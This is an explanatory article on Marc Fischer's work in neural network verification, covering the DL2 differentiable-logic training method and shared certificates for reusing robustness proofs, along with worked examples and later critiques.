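# Marc Fischer's research on neural network verification: DL2 and shared certificates

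## What neural network verification is, and Fischer's part in it

Marc Fischer is a computer scientist who worked at ETH Zurich on ways to make neural networks meet stated requirements. Much of that work is in neural network verification, where the goal is to prove that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some set. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

Fischer was first author of two papers that come at the problem from different ends. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, presented a system that turns logical requirements into a quantity that standard optimisation software can minimise. With it a user can train a network towards a requirement, or search for inputs that satisfy one. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, made proofs cheaper by reusing part of one proof to settle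 other cases. Both are joint work. DL2 has six authors and the shared certificates paper five, with Fischer and Christian Sprecher as equal contributors to the latter; Martin Vechev, an ETH professor, is a co-author of both and of everything else in this list:

- 2019: DL2, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).
- 2020: a certified defence against image transformations. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, classified an image by the most probable answer under random changes to, for instance, its rotation angle, and derived from this a range of angles over which the answer stays the same. Most of their guarantees hold with high confidence rather than certainty, and on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photo collection, they certified half of the inputs against rotations of up to 30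 degrees either way.
- 2021 and 2022: shared certificates, first as a preprint and then at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a conference on formal proofs about computer systems.
- 2023: two methods of certified training, meaning training that makes a network easier to prove robust. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, which reached its conference a year after the preprint, and Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, followed with TAPS.

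This is a selection of Fischer's work, as the bibliography *Marc Fischer* lists at least 33 papers between 2018 and 2025. Fischer later co-founded and led Invariant Labs, an ETH spin-off that builds safeguards for AI agents. Snyk (2025), a software-security company, announced its purchase of the firm on 24 June 2025.

### Networks and specifications

The networks in the shared certificates paper are feed-forward, meaning the input passes through a fixed sequence of layers and never returns to an earlier one. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b, and replaces every negative result with zero. Training sets the numbers in the matrix A and the vector b. The second operation, max(·, 0), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network that classifies handwritten digits might take in 784 pixel brightnesses and output ten scores, one per digit. Its prediction is the digit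 with the highest score.

Verification would be easy without the ReLUs. A chain of operations of the form Ax + b reduces to a single one, and simple arithmetic finds its largest and smallest values when each input ranges over an interval. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. Exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases become infeasible as networks grow.

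Researchers verify neural networks because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that preserves their meaning but alters the network's output. For example, faint noise across all pixels or a slight rotation can make a network misclassify an image of a digit that a person still recognizes.

To prove that a network has no such weakness, someone first has to state what "no such weakness" means. A specification does this. It consists of a set of inputs together with a property that the output must have on all of them. The commonest set allows every pixel of an image x to move independently by at most some amount ε:

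I(x) = { z : |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The property is usually that the network predicts the same class for every input in this set, and a network with that property is robust on that set. The set can also be defined in other ways, such as all rotations of x by up to five degrees, or all images that differ from x only inside a small square patch.

Each such specification covers only one image, and a proof for ε = 0.1 does not establish robustness at ε = 0.11. A network can also be robust but wrong, for example if it classifies a 4 and all its slightly altered versions as a 9. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

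### Why testing is not enough

If each of 784 pixels can take just three neighbouring brightness values, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images, far too many to test. Testers instead use an attack, which follows the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the input most hurt the correct answer) to search where a failure is most likely. An attack can prove that a network fails by finding an input it gets wrong, but finding none doesn't prove that no such input exists. Müller and colleagues note that networks trained against attacks often do well in such tests, yet stay hard to verify and sometimes fail under a stronger or different attack.

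Verifiers instead try to prove that a property holds, and they are either complete or incomplete. A complete verifier can decide every robustness property given enough time, but Mao and colleagues point out that this time can be exponential. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property, but it is fast. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such methods generally need at most a few minutes for networks with thousands of neurons.

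An incomplete verifier must still be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. If it fails to prove a property, the property may still be true. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of test images for which the network is correct and robust. Testing the network with an attack gives an upper bound.

### Abstract interpretation, layer by layer

The shared certificates paper, like much of the field, relies on abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Timon Gehr and colleagues were the first to apply it to neural networks, with a system named AI². Gehr later co-authored DL2.

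The verifier pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. It starts with a simple shape, called an abstraction, that contains the entire input region. For each layer in turn, it computes a new abstraction that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous one. At the output, it checks whether every point in the last abstraction has the required property.

The method is sound if each shape encloses all the values that can occur, because the last shape then encloses all the real outputs, and any property that holds for the whole shape holds for them. But the last shape usually also contains points that no input in the region can produce. If one of these points violates the property, the proof fails, even though the network may satisfy the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states that after a failed proof, we do not know whether the property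 holds.

The simplest abstraction is the Box, which gives each neuron its own interval of possible values. If the inputs to a layer have centre c and radius δ (half the width of each interval), the affine step Ax + b produces the centre Ac + b and the radius |A|δ, where |A| is A with all minus signs removed. For the ReLU, the verifier applies max(·, 0) to both ends of each interval.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to see this at work:

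- h₁ = ReLU(0.2·x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.2·x₁)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each take any value in [0.3, 0.7], and the property to prove is that the score h₁ + h₂ − 0.4 is above 0. The term 0.2·x₁ lies in [0.06, 0.14]. Adding it to x₂ gives h₁ the interval [0.36, 0.84]. Subtracting it from x₂ gives h₂ the interval [0.16, 0.64], because the smallest value pairs the smallest x₂ with the largest 0.2·x₁, and the largest value does the reverse. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. The score is therefore at least 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.4 = 0.12, which proves the property for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

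The Box bound of 0.12 is lower than it needs to be. Since both ReLUs are active, h₁ + h₂ is 2·x₂, and the true minimum of the score is 2·0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. Box combines h₁ = 0.36, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with h₂ = 0.16, which requires x₁ = 0.7. These values cannot occur together, but the two intervals don't capture that conflict.

The slack does not affect the proof here, but it does when the region is slightly larger. With both inputs in [0.25, 0.75], h₁ lies in [0.30, 0.90] and h₂ in [0.10, 0.70], so the Box lower bound on the score is exactly 0. The proof fails because the property requires a score above 0, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the network therefore meets the specification.

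The slack compounds in deeper networks. Müller and colleagues measured this growth and found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply a Box's radius by 10 to 100, and that ReLU layers only partly undo the expansion. They also gave an example of a small network in which the rival class trails the correct one by at least 0.3 throughout the region, but the Box bounds allow it to lead by as much as 0.6.

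### What a more precise shape buys

A Zonotope is an abstraction that also records how neurons vary together. It describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. It is the set of all points a + Ae, where a is the centre, e is the list of error terms and the matrix A (here not the layer's weights) holds the multiples. A Box is the special case in which each neuron has only its own error term.

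In the example with inputs in [0.3, 0.7], the verifier writes x₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.2e₂. The layer then gives

h₁ = 0.6 + 0.04e₁ + 0.2e₂

h₂ = 0.4 − 0.04e₁ + 0.2e₂

and in the sum the two e₁ terms cancel. The score is 0.6 + 0.4e₂, with a minimum of 0.2, which is the true one. On the larger region the same calculation yields 0.6 + 0.5e₂ and a minimum of 0.1, so the Zonotope proves the property that the Box could not.

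A Zonotope passes through any affine step without losing precision. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), another paper that Fischer co-authored, gives the new centre as Wa + c and the new matrix as WA for a step Wx + c. All the imprecision comes from ReLUs whose input may be either negative or positive. If the input y lies in [−1, 1], for example, the output follows a bent line, which a Zonotope cannot represent. A common remedy is to enclose the bent line between the parallel lines y/2 and y/2 + 1/2 and add a new error term for the gap. The neuron's own range is then −0.5 to 1, which is worse than the Box's [0, 1], but the Zonotope keeps the neuron's link to the other neurons, which usually matters more. However, each such ReLU adds a column to the matrix, whereas a Box never needs more than two numbers per neuron.

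*When to Trust AI* (2023) ranks the common shapes by precision, with intervals lowest, then Zonotopes, then general polytopes (bodies with flat faces). When a proof fails, the verifier can try a more precise shape or split the region. If it splits the larger region at x₁ = 0.5, the Box succeeds, with a bound of 0.05 on each half.

Verifiers do the same on real problems. To cover a range of rotations, the methods that Fischer and colleagues built on split it into many small ranges and prove each one separately. A standard verifier starts each proof from scratch at the first layer. Shared certificates give the same kind of proof in less time by avoiding some of this repeated work. The method still runs a sound, incomplete verifier, but it stops partway through the network when the current abstraction lies inside one from which the verifier has already proved the required output.

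DL2 turns a constraint into a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds, then follows gradients to look for a low loss, much as an attack does. This search cannot prove that a property holds. Asked for an input in [0.3, 0.7] that brings the two-neuron score down to 0 or below, it might get as low as 0.2 and then run out of time. That would be a reason to believe the score stays positive, whereas the Box's lower bound of 0.12 proves it. If the search finds such an input, running the network on it once confirms the counterexample, and the property is false. Training with DL2 uses the same approximate search to find violations, so the trained network may satisfy its constraint far more often than before, but a verifier is still needed to establish whether it does so on every input.

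## How DL2 turned logical constraints into a loss function, 2019

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss compares outputs with labels, so it does not account for requirements such as "the probability of *people* must be at most 0.05 or at least 0.95". A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating such requirements, written as logical formulas, into functions that gradient methods can minimise. DL2 stands for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic.

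### The translation

The smallest formula in DL2 is a comparison between two terms. A term can be a constant, a pixel, a network output or any other real-valued function that has a gradient almost everywhere. Fischer and colleagues gave each kind of formula a loss that is never negative:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | ξ if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
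| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

The penalty ξ is a fixed positive number, which Fischer and his coauthors set to 1 after finding that its value had little effect. The other comparisons are defined using ≤ and ≠. For example, t = t′ means "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", which gives the loss |t − t′|, and t < t′ means "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′".

DL2 has no separate loss for negation. It moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t".

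Fischer and colleagues' central theorem is that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. It follows from the table because a sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is.

Fischer and his coauthors contrasted DL2 with probabilistic soft logic, an older system that works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is x = (1, 1) and the search starts from (0.2, 0.2). Probabilistic soft logic turns the requirement into max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At the starting point x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −0.6, so the function is 0 with gradient (0, 0), and the search cannot move. DL2's loss at the same point is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1| = 1.6, with gradient (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both numbers towards 1.

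DL2 can get stuck too, because of its product rule for "or". For the constraint "p ≤ 0.05 or p ≥ 0.95", the loss at p = 0.3 is 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625. The slope there is 1 − 2p = 0.4, so descent lowers p towards 0.05, the nearer limit. At p = 0.5 the loss peaks at 0.2025 and the slope is zero, although the constraint fails. This problem is much milder than the flat region above, since any nudge away from 0.5 restores a slope. But the theorem only concerns where the loss is zero, and does not guarantee that descent will get there.

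### Training against an adversary

Fischer and colleagues distinguished training set constraints from global constraints. Training set constraints involve only training examples, so DL2 can add their loss directly to the usual training loss. Global constraints cover inputs outside the training set. For example, a robustness constraint requires that for every training image x with label y, the network still gives y a high score on every image z within distance ε of x.

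Nobody can check every z, so DL2 trains the network against an adversary. The adversary minimises the loss of "not φ" to search for a z that violates the constraint φ. An optimiser then changes the weights to lower the loss of φ at that z.

Translated literally, the adversary's loss for robustness would be

max(0, ‖x − z‖∞ − ε) + max(0, score of y at z − δ)

where ‖x − z‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel and δ is the lowest acceptable score. The two terms have different magnitudes, and gradient methods tend to reduce one greedily while neglecting the other. DL2 therefore takes the distance limit out of the loss and enforces it directly. After each gradient step it moves z to the nearest allowed point, which here just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. This is projected gradient descent. DL2 uses it only for convex sets (those that contain the whole straight line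 between any two of their points) with a fast way to find the nearest point, such as line segments and balls. All other conditions stay in the loss.

In each round, DL2 draws a batch of training examples, runs the adversary on each, and updates the weights once. The experiments used between 5 and 50 adversary steps. The update combines the ordinary classification loss with the logical loss, which is weighted by a number λ.

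### Searching for inputs

With the weights fixed, the same translation can answer questions about a finished network. The user writes a query in a style borrowed from database languages. This one asks for an adversarial example, a slightly altered picture of a 9 that network N classifies as an 8:

```
find  i[28, 28]
where i in [0, 1],
      class(N(i)) = 8,
      ‖i - nine‖∞ < 0.1
```

DL2 expands the class condition into nine comparisons, one for each rival digit. The pixel range would add 1,568 more, two per pixel, and a loss with so many terms is hard to minimise. DL2 instead passes the range to its solver, L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that accepts limits on each variable. It also splits the distance condition into one comparison per pixel, because the original form gives a gradient only for the pixel that has changed most. The solver is slower than plain gradient descent, but it is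 practical here because a query involves no batch of training data. The search occasionally restarts from new points and ends when the loss reaches zero or time runs out.

Fischer and colleagues tested 18 query templates on networks for five image datasets, with ten instances of each template per dataset and a two-minute limit. DL2 usually found a solution, and usually within 40 seconds. Queries that confined the search to the neighbourhood of a given image were the hardest on large networks. For one template, DL2 had to find an image close to a given one that two classifiers would label differently. It solved all ten instances for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and none for ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues said they did not know whether the unsolved queries had solutions.

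The number of conditions also matters. A separate test on a picture of a 9 required the changes to increase along each row of pixels, which added 756 comparisons, and DL2 still reached all nine target digits. Applying the same rule to the columns as well brought the total to 1,512 comparisons, and DL2 reached only one target digit within five minutes.

### What the training experiments found

DL2 helped most clearly when labels were scarce. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photos in 100 classes, which fall into 20 groups such as *people* (baby, boy, girl, man, woman). Fischer and colleagues used labels for only a fifth of the training images. They used another three fifths without labels, imposing the constraint that each group's total probability be close to 0 or close to 1. Constraint accuracy, the share of test cases on which the network was found to satisfy the constraint, rose from 74.8%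 to 90.9%, and prediction accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%.

In another experiment, a network was trained without correct answers to output the shortest distance from one vertex of a 15-vertex graph to each of the others. It was trained only to satisfy a formula listing properties of such distances, for instance that the starting vertex is at distance 0. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for the same kind of network trained on the true distances and 0.668 for always guessing 1.

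The results for global constraints were more mixed. A Lipschitz condition limits how fast outputs may change by keeping the distance between two outputs below a constant times the distance between their inputs. On FASHION, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, DL2 raised constraint accuracy for this condition from 0% to 98.6%, but prediction accuracy fell from 92.8% to 81.1%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same condition lowered prediction accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Fischer and colleagues described the general loss of prediction accuracy as slight, which is fair for most of their results but not for the Lipschitz result on FASHION. DL2 also did less well with a constraint that outputs change evenly along the line between two images, reaching only 42.2% constraint accuracy on MNIST and 53.2% on FASHION.

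The DL2 paper reports that training takes roughly twice as long as normal with training set constraints and ten times as long with global ones. The slowdown varies widely among global constraints. Each pass through the data takes about 2 times as long as normal with the fastest and 61 times as long with the slowest.

Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how Fischer and his colleagues measured constraint accuracy for global constraints. The appendix gives the number of adversary steps in training, and each reported result comes from whichever of the last 25 passes had the highest product of prediction and constraint accuracy. Presumably they ran the adversary on test images and counted those for which it found no violation. If so, 98.6% is an upper bound on the share of test images that satisfy the constraint.

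### Is DL2 more expressive?

Fischer and colleagues claimed that DL2 is more expressive than earlier combinations of logic and neural networks, and that its losses are easier to optimise. The first claim has held up fairly well. The main earlier methods handled rules about predicted classes or output probabilities. They could not express a Lipschitz condition or require one output to exceed another, and they did not support networks that predict quantities instead of classes.

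One of two gaps that later researchers found in DL2 is that it has no negation operator. In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) traced this to DL2's range of values, in which 0 means true and every positive number means false. A negation operator would have to turn 0 into some positive number, but there is no way to tell which. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, scores of 0.71 and 5 both give a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't show by how much the constraint is satisfied. Slusarz and colleagues concluded that little expressiveness is lost in practice, because DL2 can always push a negation inwards to a comparison.

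The other gap is that DL2's language has no quantifiers, such as "for all", and leaves them to the training procedure, as Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues pointed out in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023). That is enough for robustness, where a single "for all" comes at the front of the formula. But the theorem then covers the formula at one chosen z, while the claim about every z depends on how well the adversary searches. Their own language includes quantifiers and can express several differentiable logics, including DL2.

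DL2 also breaks the logical law that "A and A" means the same as A. It adds the two losses, so stating a requirement twice doubles its weight. This is partly a consequence of a useful property called shadow-lifting, which means that improving any one part of an "and" always improves the whole. Taking the worst part as the value of the whole would obey the law, but training would then get no signal from the other parts. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who introduced the term shadow-lifting, proved that no "and" can have this property, obey this law, and give the same result however its parts are grouped.

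In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked such properties in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Extending a 2024 conference paper, they compared seven logics and confirmed that DL2 has shadow-lifting and fails the repetition law. They also extended DL2 with an implication and a second "and" and "or" based on minimum and maximum, and showed that the result forms a residuated lattice, a structure that logicians use to give meaning to many non-classical logics. They gave DL2 a system of proof rules that derives only valid statements. Of the seven logics, they judged that only DL2 and product logic, in which "and" multiplies degrees of truth, "bear promise" for combining the algebra, the proof rules and shadow-lifting.

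### Are its losses easier to optimise?

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) trained networks with DL2 and with several fuzzy logics, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One constraint was an implication: if the network gives *car* a probability of at least 0.1, it must rank *truck* above *dog*, and similarly for other classes. On CIFAR-10, networks satisfied this constraint in 48.7% of cases with ordinary training, 52.2% with DL2 and 90.7% with the best fuzzy rule. Prediction accuracy was almost the same for DL2 and the best fuzzy rule. On traffic signs, with a constraint like the one for groups in CIFAR-100, DL2 raised constraint accuracy from 50.0% to 77.3%, about the same as the fuzzy logics.

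They thought a poor choice of λ most likely explained DL2's weak result on implication. They had tried 15 values for each combination, and accuracy rose and fell irregularly between them. The product rule, which multiplies the losses on either side of an "or", may also have contributed. DL2 reads "if A then B" as "not A or B", so a car probability of 0.3 and a shortfall of 0.1 in the ranking give a loss of only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

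In May 2026 two papers proposed a replacement, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). In the first, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) objected to DL2's central theorem. They argued that a theorem about zero loss is of little use because the training loss never reaches exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why a lower loss should mean that the constraint holds more often. The second point is a good one, since a total loss of 0.2 could come from one comparison that fails by 0.2 or from twenty that fail by 0.01 each. But the objection applies less to queries, where the search does run until the loss is zero and the theorem guarantees that the input it returns is a real solution.

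In the other paper, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with each logic and attacked them with a gradient search based on the same logic. They then ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on a sample of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table gives the average percentages over five training runs. "Survived attack" means the search found no violation.

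| Constraint and data | DL2: survived attack | DL2: verified | DL2: undecided | Ordinary training: verified | QLL: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class scores above a threshold, MNIST | 100.0 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 93.4 |
| The same, FASHION | 100.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| True class scores highest, MNIST | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| The same, FASHION | 62.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
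| Clothing never confused with footwear, FASHION | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 87.2 |
| Never both of two opposite faces, photos of dice | 95.9 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 69.7 |
| Exactly one of two opposite faces, photos of dice | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

For DL2 networks, surviving the attack was very weak evidence of passing the verifier. In the first row, 100% of the MNIST cases survived the attack, but only 53% would satisfy the constraint even if every undecided case were true. In the last row, 90% survived, but under 10% would satisfy the constraint on the same assumption. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with a search based on QLL, the share that survived in the first row fell from 100% to 62.7%. The first constraint is close to the global robustness constraint from 2019, for which Fischer and colleagues reported a constraint accuracy above 99.9% on MNIST.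 If that figure came from DL2's own search, it may be far too high.

The constraint in the first two rows is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or", so DL2's sums and products can't explain the difference there. The difference comes from the cut-off at zero, because DL2's loss stops pushing the score up once it reaches the threshold. QLL lets the loss go below zero, so training keeps raising the score past the threshold, which leaves a margin against violations that the search missed. Signal Temporal Logic, an older system that also uses negative values, got exactly the same results as QLL on these two rows.

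The cut-off affects the attack as well. Flinkow and colleagues describe an adversary that maximises the loss of the constraint. Wherever the constraint holds, DL2's version of that loss is flat at zero, so the search has no gradient to follow. Fischer and colleagues instead described an adversary that minimises the loss of "not φ", which does have a slope there. With a threshold of 0.7 and a score of 0.9, the first loss is 0 with slope 0, and the second is 0.2 with slope 1. However, the 2019 adversary's loss becomes flat as soon as it finds a violation, so it tends to stop at mild ones. The comparison may therefore understate what DL2 can do as originally designed, although DL2 would still lack a margin.

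The results also call for caution because the networks were very small and the figures varied widely between runs. DL2's 10.4% in the third row, for example, has a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Flinkow and colleagues called the experiments "purely demonstrative". They also designed QLL, and one of them, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, co-authored every later assessment discussed here except the 2023 comparison of DL2 with fuzzy logics. Still, QLL had the higher verified share in all seven rows.

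Flinkow and colleagues call DL2 "ad-hoc", in contrast to fuzzy logics, which have a long-established theory. This accurately describes DL2's origins. Fischer and colleagues chose rules that make the loss zero exactly when the formula holds and give it a gradient almost everywhere, but they did not set out to preserve the laws of logic. The Rocq proofs suggest that DL2, at least once extended, has more logical structure than "ad-hoc" implies. The more serious problem is with the gradients, which Fischer and colleagues wanted to be usable. They are good at moving a network towards a constraint that it violates, but they disappear once the constraint holds, even if only barely.

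## How shared certificates reuse one proof for many cases, 2022

Proving that a network meets its requirements is slow partly because a single requirement can require hundreds of proofs. Suppose an attacker can change any 2×2 square of an MNIST digit. The square fits in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and at each one the four covered pixels can take any brightness while the others stay fixed. Verifiers treat each position as a separate specification, and the image counts as robust only if all 729 proofs succeed. A CIFAR-10 photo is slightly larger and needs 961 proofs.

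For a small network with 1,400 neurons, the 729 proofs for one image took 2.1 seconds in total. At that rate, the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set would take almost six hours for one kind of attack and one network. In *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification* (2022), co-author Gagandeep Singh put the usual number of specifications for a safety-critical network at 10,000 to 100,000. If the network fails, its developers repair or retrain it and then have to redo the proofs.

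### When one proof contains another

The shared certificates paper builds on the observation that even when two input regions barely overlap, the abstraction of one can lie wholly inside that of the other after a few layers of the network. Fischer and colleagues call this subsumption. If the verifier has already proved that the larger abstraction leads to the required output, it needs no further work on the smaller one.

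The earlier two-neuron network, with h₁ = ReLU(0.2·x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.2·x₁), shows how this can happen. For inputs in [0.3, 0.7], Box proved the score h₁ + h₂ − 0.4 positive from the intervals [0.36, 0.84] and [0.16, 0.64]. In a second region, which resembles a patch, x₁ can be anything in [0, 1] and x₂ is fixed at 0.5. This region is not inside the first, because x₁ can fall outside [0.3, 0.7]. But the layer multiplies x₁ by only 0.2, so h₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and h₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. Both intervals fit inside the earlier ones, so the earlier proof also covers the second region.

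Fischer and colleagues measured how often this happens in a robustly trained MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They picked 1,000 images for which a Box verifier could prove robustness to changes of up to ε in every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On each image they tried 2×2 patches at two random positions. With ε = 0.1, the all-pixel abstraction contained the patch abstraction in 61.4% of cases after the first layer and 82.7% after the fifth. With ε = 0.2, the shares were 62.9% and 86.6%.

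They suggested two reasons for the rise. Abstractions get looser from layer to layer, which makes one more likely to contain another. Networks also tend to map similar images to similar internal values, as they turn pixels into something closer to "this is a 7". Both reasons are conjectures, and the paper has no experiment that separates them.

### Building and using a template

A template is an abstraction at an intermediate layer k from which the verifier has already proved the required output. For a given image, the method works as follows:

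1. Let every pixel change by up to ε, and find by binary search the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the required output.
2. Take the abstraction from that proof at layer k and enclose it in a Box.
3. The Box is usually larger than the shape inside it, so the proof may no longer go through. Use a second binary search to find how far the Box must shrink towards its centre before the verifier can prove the output from it. The result is the template.
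4. Push each new specification through the first k layers. If its abstraction lies inside the template, the specification is proved.
5. If not, carry on from layer k to the output as in ordinary verification.

In the two-neuron example, a Zonotope verifier centred on (0.5, 0.5) can prove the property for any ε below 0.3. At ε = 0.29, the enclosing Box is [0.252, 0.948] for h₁ and [0.052, 0.748] for h₂, and its lowest corner has a score of −0.096, so the proof fails. Shrinking the Box to 86% of its width gives a template of about [0.301, 0.899] and [0.101, 0.699], with a lowest score just above 0. This template is wider than the intervals from the first region, so it matches more regions. For instance, x₁ = 0.5 with x₂ in [0.4, 0.75] gives h₁ values up to 0.85, which the template contains but the first region's intervals do not. If x₂ ranges up to 0.9, h₁ reaches 1.0 and there is no match,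 so the verifier completes the proof itself and finds a minimum score of 0.4.

In the first search, binary search can miss the largest provable ε because DeepZ, the Zonotope verifier in these experiments, sometimes fails on a small region but succeeds on a larger one that contains it. This may reduce the number of matches but has no other harmful effect.

One search over ε can serve several layers, because only the boxing and shrinking need to be repeated for each layer. The method then checks each new case against the earliest template and tries the next one if the case doesn't fit. It can also use several templates per layer. For patches, Fischer and colleagues divided the pixels into groups, such as the four quarters of the image, and built each template by letting one group vary. For rotations, they centred the templates on copies of the image turned by different angles.

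### Why templates are Boxes

A template saves time only if checking for a match is much faster than finishing the proof. If the template is a Box, the check takes two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200. If the new abstraction is a Zonotope, the verifier first computes its outer Box by adding up the absolute values in each row of its matrix. This step doesn't change the result of the check, because a shape fits inside a Box exactly when its outer Box does.

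Checking whether something lies inside a general Zonotope is far harder, because the known methods enumerate its corners or faces, which become extremely numerous in high dimensions. The polyhedra used by the DeepPoly verifier, another common family of shapes, would require solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for every check, which Fischer and colleagues judged too slow.

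### Soundness and precision

The paper proves two theorems about the method. The first is that the method is sound if the underlying verifier is sound and every point in every template leads to the required output. A sound verifier's abstraction at layer k contains every value that the new inputs can produce there. If the template contains that abstraction, it contains those values too, so they all lead to the required output. This holds however the template was found, so a sloppy search can't produce a false proof.

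According to the second theorem, the method proves at least everything that the underlying verifier proves alone. The theorem requires that stopping at layer k and then resuming gives the same result as running straight through, which holds whenever each layer's abstraction depends only on those before it. The method turns only the template into a Box and keeps the new case as a Zonotope, so after a failed match the verifier continues with the same Zonotope it would have had anyway. A verifier that can't resume this way can start again from the first layer, which takes extra time.

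Templates could in principle also add precision. If a slower, more precise verifier had checked the template, a match might prove a case that the usual verifier cannot. Fischer and colleagues pursued only speed and left this for future work.

### How much time a template can save

Suppose each of a network's L layers takes the verifier equally long. Ordinary verification takes each specification through all L layers. With templates at layer k, every specification goes through the first k, and only those without a match go through the remaining L − k. If ρ is the match rate, the saving is a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the ordinary time. Against this stands an overhead c, also as a fraction of the ordinary time, for building the templates and comparing new cases with them. In the form that Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, use for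 their later study of the method's limits, the result is

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

In a seven-layer network with templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1, verification is 2.19 times faster at a match rate of 0.9, but only 1.13 times faster at 0.3. With no matches, it runs at 0.91 times the original speed. The method breaks even at a match rate of 0.14.

Placing a template at an earlier layer saves more computation per match but produces fewer matches. Adding templates produces more matches but raises c, although c falls when the work of building them is spread over many specifications. No formula gives ρ, so good settings have to be found by experiment.

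### Results for patches

Fischer and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer, and the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network had seven layers of 200 neurons and another had nine layers of 500. All four had undergone certified training against patches, so the results don't cover ordinarily trained networks. The MNIST networks classified 98.3% and 95.3% of images correctly, while the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 48% correctly.

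For the seven-layer networks, one template per layer gave these match rates and average times per image:

| Template layer | MNIST: matched | MNIST: time | CIFAR-10: matched | CIFAR-10: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.10 s | – | 3.27 s |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 s | 0.1% | 2.98 s |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 s | 27.1% | 2.53 s |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 s | 33.7% | 2.32 s |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 s | 34.4% | 2.47 s |
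| 2 and 3 | 94.1% | 1.09 s | 33.7% | 2.49 s |

The match rate on MNIST rises sharply between layers 1 and 2 and barely changes after layer 3, so templates at later layers only delay the point where verification can stop. Templates at layers 2 and 3 became the standard setting. With it, the speed-ups were 1.9 and 2.0 on the two MNIST networks and 1.3 and 1.2 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. For 3×3 patches, the speed-up was around 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

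CIFAR-10's match rate was low mainly because templates can only match provable cases, and fewer of its cases were provable. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network had proofs for 42.2% of patch positions, compared with 97.0% on MNIST. Templates matched about 80% of the provable cases on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier ran 9% faster with templates at layer 1 than without templates, even though almost nothing matched and it had to do nearly all its usual work plus the overhead. Something other than reuse must explain this, perhaps a difference in implementation or variation in timing (each time is the mean of three runs). A speed-up of 1.2 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that reuse saves time.

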